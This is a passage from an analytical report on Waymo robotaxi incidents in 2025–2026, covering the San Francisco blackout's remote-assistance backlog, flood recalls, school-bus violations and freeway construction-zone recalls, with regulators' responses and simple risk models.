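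As a fleet grows, the number of requests for help varies less relative to its average, so the operator can safely keep a smaller share of its agents idle. Large call centres benefit from the same effect, but it depends on callers having unrelated problems. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, and an operator that has cut its spare staff is less able to handle the surge.

Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, later told city supervisors that the company does "a very detailed analysis on the demand for such requests" and can add agents to match. On 20 December the extra agents evidently came too late or were too few, though the approach may well work for ordinary demand.

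### The part played by the phone network

Early reports, including Axios's, suggested that the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. Smith also considered this possibility before Waymo gave its explanation.

The later evidence points to the queue of requests rather than lost connections. Requests for assistance travel over the same mobile network as the replies, so a general network failure would have reduced the number reaching the agents, but Waymo reports a very large number. Most of the stalled cars also drove on eventually, and those waiting for an agent's answer needed a connection to receive it. Neither Waymo nor the city lists lost connections among the causes, although Waymo would have had good reason to mention a failure it could blame on the phone companies.

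Weak coverage in some streets could still have lengthened the queue by slowing down individual requests. In the fourth row of the table, an extra minute per request nearly triples the queue. But nobody has published evidence that this happened, and the blackout would probably have overloaded the agents even with a perfect network.

### The queue on the telephone

City staff who wanted a stalled car moved had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders and wait in a queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. The longest lasted 53 minutes. If the total includes that call, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes each.

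The dispatchers had little time to spare because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, against an average of 2,785. Calls to the fire department rose by 58 per cent. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that had delayed answers to the cars. The hotline, which was the backup for a stuck car, therefore slowed when the most cars were stuck. Cruise had failed in North Beach because of the same kind of shared fault.

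Mayor Daniel Lurie got through more easily. He called Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He said that Waymo complied. Cities can't rely on a mayor calling a chief executive, especially once they have four or five robotaxi companies to contact.

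The hotline had also failed before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after Lurie sent a text message. SFMTA mentions this in a footnote, but it is some of the most damaging evidence in the filing, because it means Waymo had six months' notice before the blackout that its hotline could fail in an emergency.

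### Whose failure it was

Waymo attributed the failure to the unusual size of the blackout and to a cautious rule that the company had outgrown. It called the circumstances "a novel challenge" and told the CPUC that they raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. The rule, a confirmation check, does account for the queue, but the size of the blackout is a weaker explanation. The blackout was one of six PG&E outages over the holidays, according to KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis*, although it was presumably the largest. San Francisco is also prone to earthquakes, and Aaron Peskin had warned in 2023 about a power cut.

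Philip Koopman told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure", in which Waymo could not help so many robotaxis at once. He thought the cars' software had probably not failed. He also said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The timeline supports that criticism, since Waymo did not suspend service until almost an hour after the surge and nearly three hours after dispatchers began calling the hotline.

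Waymo didn't immediately cancel trips and pause service because its procedure was to get riders to their destinations, incident response manager Sam Cooper told the supervisors. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reports. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new riders while completing the trips already under way, which would have reduced the number of cars at dark signals from mid-afternoon.

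Koopman's distinction between management and software is not entirely clear-cut, because the software determines when cars request confirmation, and those requests set the staff's workload. The jam could have been prevented by managers adding agents or pausing earlier, or by engineers making the cars send fewer requests. Koopman is right, though, that a car that requests confirmation and waits is doing what its designers intended.

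Missy Cummings directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the federal road safety regulator. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for federal regulation of remote operations, including a guaranteed backup for catastrophic failures. In her view, remote staff are there for the moments when the system doesn't respond as it should.

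A rule could set a minimum number of agents per car, which would be easy to check, but the number an operator needs depends on how often its cars request help and how many do so at once. A limit on waiting times under a specified emergency load would address the problem more directly. Waymo would probably oppose such a limit. In its January filing, it opposed a response-time standard even for calls from its own passengers, arguing that staffing needs will change as fleets grow and cars handle more situations without help.

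City officials were less interested in assigning blame. They conceded that they couldn't use their records to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout, and asked the CPUC to concentrate on larger fleets and worse disasters. They wanted operators to draw up emergency plans in consultation with local agencies, test them in joint exercises and update them as their fleets grow. Koopman and Cummings both favoured extra permit requirements above a certain fleet size. Tying requirements to fleet size seems the most useful common ground, because an emergency plan that works for 100 cars may fail for 1,000 even if the cars are identical.

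Smith raised a different objection, about the minimal risk condition. He thinks that if a Waymo waiting for advice just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, rather than level 4. For four years he has been asking SAE to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. Some of the worst stops on 20 December would have failed a standard that ruled out stopping in the middle of a junction.

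### Classifying the blackout

| Question | 20 December 2025 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did anyone name the condition? | Dark signals yes, in state law and Waymo's design, though not in its declared domain; a whole district of them, apparently not | High |
| 2. Did anyone write down what to do? | For one car yes: treat the signal as an all-way stop, and ask if unsure. For a car that gets no answer, apparently only to wait | Moderate |
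| 3. Did the car detect the condition? | Usually, as the 7,000 crossings show | High |
| 4. Did it choose the required action? | Mostly yes: it asked and waited. Cars that stopped inside a junction are harder to excuse | Moderate |
| 5. Did the support hold? | No: the agents and the hotline both fell behind | High |
| Likely cause | Fleet support failure, with a missing behaviour requirement | High on the first part, moderate on the second |

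The San Francisco blackout is the clearest fleet support failure among the robotaxi cases, because Waymo itself has described the mechanism and the city's records are consistent with that description. Nobody could check Cruise's accounts of North Beach.

Ordinary testing would have missed this failure. A single car placed in front of a dark traffic signal, with an agent ready to reply, will cross safely, and so will each of 829 cars tested one at a time. The failure appears only when hundreds of cars send requests at once and the test includes the real number of agents.

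The missing requirement is what a car should do when no agent answers its request. Waymo's filing says that cars wait until an agent responds, and it mentions no time limit. After three minutes, for example, a car could turn right and pull over in a side street, or treat the junction as a four-way stop and proceed once other drivers let it in. Both options carry some risk, and the second seems to partly defeat the purpose of the original check. But with either option, a shortage of agents would delay the car without leaving it blocking the junction.

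### The hearing in March 2026

The Board of Supervisors' Land Use and Transportation Committee questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Cooper apologised and accepted full responsibility for the "communication gaps" of that evening. He said of contact with first responders, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

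Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the agents worked in the Philippines and asked how they could assess an emergency in San Francisco. Jain replied that their location had made no difference. He was probably right about the delay, since a signal to an agent abroad takes only an extra tenth of a second and the wait was several minutes. But local knowledge might matter more in an earthquake, when an agent has to know which streets are still open.

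Waymo's representatives wouldn't say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic, how many staff the company had added for surges or when its capacity would increase. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, but Cooper wouldn't commit to that. Such a link might have helped on Grant Avenue, where the city sent two messages and then spent at least ten minutes trying to reach a person. California's rules of July 2026 now require operators to act on such messages.

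Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED the next day that Waymo's support system was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Her assessment fits the staffing calculation above.

### What Waymo changed

The most important change reduces the number of requests that cars send to remote assistance. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Jain as saying that cars at dark traffic lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the invented example, cutting requests from 12 a minute to 8 would have helped as much as adding any number of agents, and the new system should cut them much further.

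It also removes a safeguard. At the edge of a blackout, some junctions have power and others don't, and a single junction may have working lights in only one direction. A car prepared for a blackout may too readily treat the cross traffic as having no signal either. Waymo presumably judged that its cars can now handle this on their own. It may be right, since it has far more driving experience than in its early deployment, but it hasn't published the evidence.

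The second change is an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. This answers Koopman's complaint about the late pause, if someone is willing to suspend a profitable service. Waymo also told officials that it had set up a system for prioritizing problems, given its hotline staff more training and arranged a line of communication for large events.

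After an earthquake, cars would request help with rubble, cracked roads, leaking gas and people walking in the street, and the answers would differ from block to block. Telling the fleet that the power is out would remove only a fraction of these requests. The better alert and the extra staff would still help, but the agents could face a longer queue than in December.

### The outages and storms that followed

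San Francisco had another power outage of similar scale on Saturday 18 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Thousands of customers in San Francisco without power, PG&E says* (2026) reports that it affected 120,938 customers at 10.10 a.m., mainly around the Presidio and Golden Gate Park, and knocked out traffic lights. By late that morning, just over 9,000 customers were still without power, according to KTVU's *PG&E outage cuts power for thousands in San Francisco* (2026). Neither report mentions stalled Waymo cars.

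That is only mildly encouraging. Reporters covering the first hours of a power cut may not have been looking for robotaxis. More importantly, the July outage happened in daylight and was mostly over within a couple of hours. In December, the cars had crossed dark signals for five hours before the queue became unmanageable, so even the old system might have coped in July. Still, a second outage of that size in seven months makes it harder to call the first one extraordinary.

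Waymo has changed more visibly in how willing it is to pause service. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that it suspended all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, before a series of storms arrived and with no end date. Its cars had held up traffic on flooded streets the week before.

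## Flooded roads, 2026

Waymo had dealt with floodwater for months before it suspended service ahead of San Francisco's November storms. The worst case was in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 20 April 2026, when an empty car drove onto a flooded road and the current carried it into Salado Creek. Waymo's report to the regulator shows that the car had detected the water before driving in. Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet.

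### The car in Salado Creek

San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain that day, according to WMMO (2026). FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, both at the "Considerable" threat level, the middle of three.

The car was on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected floodwater it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The report doesn't mention the creek. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* says Waymo confirmed to the San Antonio Express-News that the water had pulled the car into a waterway, and that retrieving it near Pletz Park took most of the following Friday.

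Waymo already had warnings about flooding. About two weeks earlier, another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive (Clayton, 2026, *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service*). In Phoenix, cars had got stuck in floodwater with passengers aboard, including during a September storm after which Waymo paused service for three days. Waymo also paused Bay Area rides on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning (Particle.news, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service*).

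So by April Waymo knew about floodwater and had some weather limits. The chronology in its recall report starts on 20 April and includes none of the earlier incidents.

Other cases are known only because somebody filmed them. Video from the Austin station KXAN shows two Waymo cars driving into a large pool of water and stopping there, according to Newswav. Hoodline (2026) gives the location as Riverside Drive. Motor1 describes a rider's video of a Waymo driving through a flooded area with the water almost up to the window. That car finished its trip, so the public might never have learned about the ride if she hadn't posted the video.

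### Why water depth is hard to measure

A car can detect water fairly easily, but measuring its depth is much harder. Still water, like wet concrete, reflects much of a lidar's light forward, away from the car. The standard equations for reflection imply that the share is about two-thirds for a sensor two metres above the road and water 30 metres ahead. Water also strongly absorbs the near-infrared light that most car lidars use, and mud scatters what is left, so very little returns from the road underneath. The sensor data may look much the same whether the water is 5 centimetres deep or 50.

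Radar works well in rain, but car radar waves penetrate less than a millimetre into water. Cameras record the colour of the water's surface and whatever it reflects. They also give indirect evidence of depth, such as how much of a kerb or another car's wheel is visible, but there may be few such clues on an empty road at night.

The car's map offers another method. Still water is level, so if the map records the height of the road, z, and the car can locate the edge of the water, then the depth at any point x is

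depth(x) = z(edge) − z(x)

Suppose a road falls by 3 centimetres per metre towards the bottom of a dip, and the water begins 15 metres before the lowest point. The water is 45 centimetres deep at that point. If the car misplaces the water's edge by 2 metres, its depth estimate is off by only 6 centimetres, which is good enough for deciding whether to cross.

The method works less well in a flash flood because fast water is not level, waves and debris blur its edge, and the current may have washed away part of the road since it was mapped. The danger also depends on the water's speed. About a foot of fast-moving water can carry away a small car, while the same depth of still water might only stall it. To judge the San Antonio road properly, the software would have needed to estimate the speed of the current as well as the depth.

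### Why the car may have slowed without stopping

According to Waymo, cars with the defect "may slow but not stop" when they detect a potentially impassable flooded lane on "higher speed roadways." Waymo has not explained why this happened on faster roads in particular. The most likely reason, though this is inference, is that its engineers weighed the flood against the danger of stopping in fast traffic.

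A car that brakes firmly, but not as hard as in an emergency stop, slows at 3 metres per second squared and needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph and 21 metres from 25 mph. A driver following at 40 mph who takes two seconds to react travels 36 metres before braking, on a wet road and perhaps in the dark. If that driver hits the stopped car without braking, the crash involves about two and a half times as much energy as one at 25 mph.

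Most water on roads is also shallow. Let p be the probability that a particular patch is too deep to cross, F the harm from driving into deep water, and S the expected harm from stopping in the lane. Continuing has an expected cost of p × F, so the car should stop when

p > S / F

If S/F were 1 in 50 on a quiet street and 1 in 5 on a faster road (both figures are invented), a 10 per cent chance that a patch was too deep would justify stopping on the quiet street but not on the faster road. Slowing down would seem a sensible compromise, because it gives the sensors more time and makes the car less likely to lose control in the water.

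But slowing down makes sense only as a first step. As the car approaches, it should get a better estimate of p, and drivers behind have time to slow too, which makes stopping less dangerous. A good rule would therefore require the car to decide again before it reaches the water. The San Antonio car slowed, which carried some of the risk of braking in traffic, but it still drove into the flood.

### A wrong rule or a broken one

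The recall report rules out the simplest explanation, that the car mistook the water for ordinary wet asphalt. It doesn't show how deep the software estimated the water to be. Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" suggests that the car detected a risk without a firm measurement of depth, so poor depth perception may still have contributed.

If Waymo's engineers wrote a rule for faster roads that required only slowing down, the car followed an inadequate rule, and the failure was a missing behaviour requirement. If the rule was to stop or turn back, the software failed to follow it, which was a policy failure. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

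Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect. That is consistent with a deliberate rule, but a bug in software shared by every car would also affect them all. The recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, which is slightly better evidence for a shared design choice, although the two generations may share much of their code.

There may have been no explicit rule. Human drivers usually slow down for water and then drive through it, mostly without harm, and a planner trained on human driving could learn to do the same. Waymo's separate validation layer is supposed to block paths that exceed physical limits, but it evidently let this one through. An inadequate requirement seems the most likely explanation, because slowing without stopping, particularly on faster roads, looks more like intended behavior than a malfunction. Waymo's internal requirements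 from before 20 April would confirm this or rule it out.

### The repair made on the same day

On 20 April, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Because Waymo owns every affected car, it could apply the limits to the whole fleet that day without writing to any owners. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) points out that the recall filing revealed the fleet's size.

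The report defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". A car could therefore count as having the interim remedy if its permitted conditions had changed but its driving software had not. The new limits made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater, but nothing in the report indicates that they handled it any better after the change.

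This kind of repair reduces service because a storm warning covers a large area, while the dangerous water may cover only a few short stretches of road. Suppose a warning area contains 100 stretches of faster road, and two of them flood. Closing all 100 keeps the cars out of the water but closes 98 usable stretches. If Waymo closes only the ten that its maps mark as prone to flooding, and both floods are among them, it loses eight usable stretches. But a blocked drain can flood a road that has never flooded before, and closing the marked stretches won't keep cars off that road.

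In San Antonio, Waymo went further and stopped carrying passengers. It had launched there only in February, in an area of 60 square miles. Clayton reported on 10 May that rides would probably resume that week, but they were still suspended when storms reached Atlanta on 20 May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. During the pause, Waymo kept testing its cars in the city with trained specialists on board.

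Weather limits also depend on timely forecasts. On 20 April, the San Antonio area had official warnings, so a strict enough limit could have kept the car off the road if the warnings came before it set out. In Atlanta a month later, flooding began before official warnings were issued.

### Atlanta, one month later

More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour of 20 May. Waymo told the city's main newspaper, AJC (2026), that the flooding began before forecasters had issued a flash flood advisory. It also said that its weather monitoring didn't rely only on official alerts, but the other inputs evidently didn't lead it to take the cars off the road in time either.

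AJC videographer Rachael Knudsen was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times. It first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. Near Morehouse College it drove into a flooded road "at normal speed", jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then left the water by itself. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, although the left held less water and other cars were getting through there. An agent had to reverse it again. The journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours, and she finished it in an Uber with a human driver.

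The Morehouse incident looks like a different fault from the one in San Antonio, where the car slowed because it had detected the water. Knudsen's car apparently didn't slow at all, which suggests that it missed the water or badly underestimated it. Her account is the only public evidence, and a passenger can't see what the software detected. But Waymo said afterwards that it would improve its cars' ability "to detect and avoid" flash floods, so it seems to have thought that detection needed work too.

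The first stop shows a problem with the minimal risk condition. Pulling off the road is usually a good way to reach it, but car parks can flood too. A car searching for a safe place to stop in a storm has to assess the water there with the same sensors that led it to leave the road.

Waymo said only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and the storm had temporarily delayed "a handful" of others. Transport Topics describes an unoccupied car that got stuck on a flooded road. So cars still entered floodwater after the interim repair, but the repair covered only faster roads, and some of these incidents may have happened on slower streets. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. The following week, AJC reported that the Atlanta cars were carrying riders again.

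### Cars that stopped for water

Waymo's cars have also stopped unnecessarily for water. In Austin, one stalled at a puddle on North Lamar and blocked traffic, forcing other vehicles to go around it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road*. Newswav reports that other cars drove through the puddle easily.

On 18 November 2026, water spouted from manhole covers on Oak Street in San Francisco and flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the flooding at about 10.20 a.m., blocking one of the few passable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, complained that the car was in the shallowest lane. Across town, Edward Frazer had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over at least ten times. He could no longer reach the company's support staff and guessed that too many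 people were calling.

If Frazer guessed correctly, the storm overloaded Waymo's staff much as the blackout had. Waymo had prepared better this time. It tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). But as in December, the pause came after cars had begun blocking streets. Five days later, Waymo decided to stop service before the next storms arrived, which was a more complete but more expensive response.

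There is little evidence that the April recall led to these stops, though a company may well make its other cars more cautious after one ends up in a creek. Videos of Waymo cars stalling in rainstorms were already circulating before the recall became public, according to Insurance Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis*.

In the formula above, a more cautious car stops at a lower value of p. That prevents some cars from driving into deep water but strands more of them at puddles. A better estimate of depth would reduce both mistakes. Copying human drivers would help at puddles like the one on North Lamar, but it's a poor general rule because people also drive into deep water. Fifteen minutes after the Oak Street stop, San Francisco firefighters were rescuing two people whose cars were stuck in floodwater elsewhere in the city.

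| Question | San Antonio, 20 April | Atlanta, near Morehouse College, 20 May | Oak Street, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did anyone name the condition? | Not in the domain Waymo published in California; it already had some internal weather limits | Yes, in the April recall, but for faster roads | Not in the published domain |
| 2. Did anyone write down what to do? | Unclear; perhaps only to slow down | Unclear | Unclear, especially for a car that has already stopped |
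| 3. Did the car detect the condition? | Yes, though perhaps not its depth | Apparently not in time | Probably |
| 4. Did it choose the required action? | No, if the rule was to stop | It could not, if it missed the water | It stopped, but in a useful lane |
| 5. Did the support hold? | No sign that the car asked for help | The car got out by itself | Doubtful: at least one rider elsewhere could not reach staff |
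| Likely cause | Missing behaviour requirement, possibly policy failure | Perception failure | Missing behaviour requirement, possibly policy failure |
| Confidence | High that the car saw water, low on the rule | Low: it rests on one passenger's account | Low: the evidence is a video from outside the car |

### The final remedy

In its report of 6 May, Waymo said the final remedy was still in development. Five days later, NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo had promised "additional software safeguards", according to Traffic Technology Today. S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software* reports that Waymo paused freeway service in May partly to work on how its vehicles handle flooded roads. It is unclear whether Waymo has since filed a final remedy for the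 flood recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes a software remedy for a separate recall over freeway construction zones.

The software matters because Waymo's exclusions are narrower than the entry in the standard vocabularies, NHTSA's checklist and PAS 1883, which list the flooded roadway itself. Before April, Waymo's published domain in California didn't exclude floods, but Waymo could pause service under its unpublished limits when forecasters warned of them. The April change added exclusions for conditions that made a flooded, higher-speed road more likely. Waymo was still excluding the risk of a flood, judged from weather and maps. This is easier to apply than a ban on flooded roads because the car doesn't have to recognise a flooded road.

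A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, when no weather control is active. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to that kind of flood, and the company did not answer.

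## Closed freeway lanes, police directions and school buses, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars failed to handle school buses with flashing lights, rows of cones and police officers in the road. Some of the failures recurred after Waymo had repaired them. A developer might overlook burst water mains, but is unlikely to overlook these three conditions, which learner drivers study and traffic law covers.

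Waymo had advertised some of these skills. In an August 2023 blog post, it described its cars driving around construction zones day and night, responding to handheld signs and changing lanes for roadworks where the proper signs were missing (Waymo, 2023). When it opened freeway rides in November 2025, it used the same software and sensors as on city streets, with extra simulation and closed-course tests. It had trained the system for both "rare" and "inevitable" conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo also said it had developed freeway protocols with law enforcement (TechSpot, *Waymo expands robotaxi service*).

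### School buses and a rule about getting out of the way

In Texas, drivers who approach a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but started moving again too early.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a news report of an incident in Georgia. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, crossed in front of it near students getting off, turned left around it and passed its extended stop arm. The agency asked Waymo whether each car in such an incident was inside its operational design domain, whether the cars' approach to school buses varied between domains, and how often each car had encountered a stopped bus.

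Waymo gave its explanation in December, when it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company says its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, before the trouble started. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

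It makes sense for a car to wait while a bus loads children, and to get out of the way of a bus that is trying to leave. A rule about clearing the way could have helped San Francisco's firefighters in 2023, when a Cruise car sat where a ladder truck needed to park. The two rules conflict only when the software classifies the car as both required to wait for the bus and blocking it.

A simple model shows how a conflict can appear without anyone changing either rule. Let r be the software's estimate of the probability that the car is blocking the bus, B the penalty for blocking it and L the penalty for driving past a stop arm. The car sets off when

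r × B > L

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10 and L is 5. If the old software estimates r at 0.2, the left side is 2 and the car waits. If the new software estimates r at 0.6, the left side is 6 and the car goes, even though B and L haven't changed. Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs the two rules, and a trained planner may not contain explicit numbers. Even so, an engineer who reviewed only the rules would have found no change in them.

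After Waymo's repair, getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. In the model, the car now waits while the stop arm is out, whatever the value of r. This should be more durable than correcting the predictions, which a later release could change again. A fixed order also has a drawback, because an ambulance may come up behind a car that is waiting for a bus. A human driver would probably edge aside without passing the stop arm, and the requirement would have to include that too.

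Conflicts like this are easy to miss because so many are possible. The 47 skills on Waymo's published list make 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 pairs. Most pairs never conflict, but a team that tests each skill separately won't find the ones that do.

The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm folded back. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

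### School bus violations after the repair

Austin's school district reported 19 violations by Waymo cars, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The November cases are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some of those cars may not have received it yet. The December case is harder to explain this way. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during bus loading and unloading times, according to The Robot Report. Waymo refused and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

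On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin passed another school bus, apparently for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The morning was clear and dry, and the bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

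The software evidently had low confidence in its reading of the scene, so perception was part of the problem. But it cautiously requested help, and the human answer was wrong. A month or two later, all seven operators assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The Austin case shows why that is hard to guarantee. A car can reject bad advice only if its own sensor data contradicts the advice, and this car had requested help because its sensor data was inconclusive. It could have kept waiting until the stop arms folded back, which would have delayed it by perhaps a minute.

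The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, and the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to how much risk the cars add, but it does little to explain why a car that had already stopped set off again.

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to examine whether the software update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it knew of came after Waymo had finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The agency treats the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*).

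Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if the monthly rate had fallen sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the repair, and the period afterwards may have been several times as long. But a complete repair would have left almost no incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, the later months went better, although school buses hardly run in the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

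### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had not recognised the signs. The roadworks were planned, so Waymo could have added them to the cars' map beforehand. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

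On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026).

Cones are a weak barrier for software because a car can physically drive between them. US guidance allows cones along a closed freeway lane to stand 30 metres or more apart, a distance a car at 65 mph covers in about a second. The software has to join separate cones into a line, work out which side is closed and retain that conclusion between cones. If a lorry hides two cones, the line the software detects will have a gap.

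Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The priority problem resembles the one with school buses. Where lanes merge at a closure, other vehicles squeeze in from the side and the closed lane looks empty, so a planner that puts avoiding collisions first is likely to move into the closed lane. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what Slade described.

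The filing's "and/or" makes the failure hard to classify, because it leaves open whether the cars missed the closure or noticed it and drove in anyway. Different cars may have failed in different ways, or Waymo's engineers may have been unable to separate the causes in a system whose parts are trained together.

The incidents also came in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Every car runs the same software, so if one enters a closure by mistake, the next is likely to do the same. If the cars in each group entered the same closure, a warning to the whole fleet after the first car's mistake could have kept the rest out. Cruise had described such a warning in its 2022 safety plan.

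### The June repair and the incidents that followed

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also improves how the car responds to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo changed its operations as well, to identify planned works more reliably and make more use of remote assistance if a car still entered a zone. It began installing the update on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

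The list is sensible and covers both explanations for the May failures, but the problem came back. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November.

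That makes eleven incidents in 40 days, compared with the thirteen that Waymo listed over 38 days in the spring. The similarity may be partly coincidental. The fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring period, and it hasn't published how many closures its cars handled correctly in either period. If a repair made each car ten times more reliable but the fleet met ten times as many closures, California's regulators and road workers would still face the same number of incidents.

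The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November and announced the ban six days later. The ban covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets too, so the pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

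On 19 November Waymo filed another recall with NHTSA, number 26E086, over closed freeway lanes. Rivers gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet, including both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. One press report gave 3,871, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, but that is the number in the June recall, so somebody probably copied it from there. Waymo's interim remedy was to take the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent one, just as it had kept them away from the problem in the flood recall.

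### Waymo's reply about injuries

Waymo said the closed-lane events arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company also pointed to its overall crash record.

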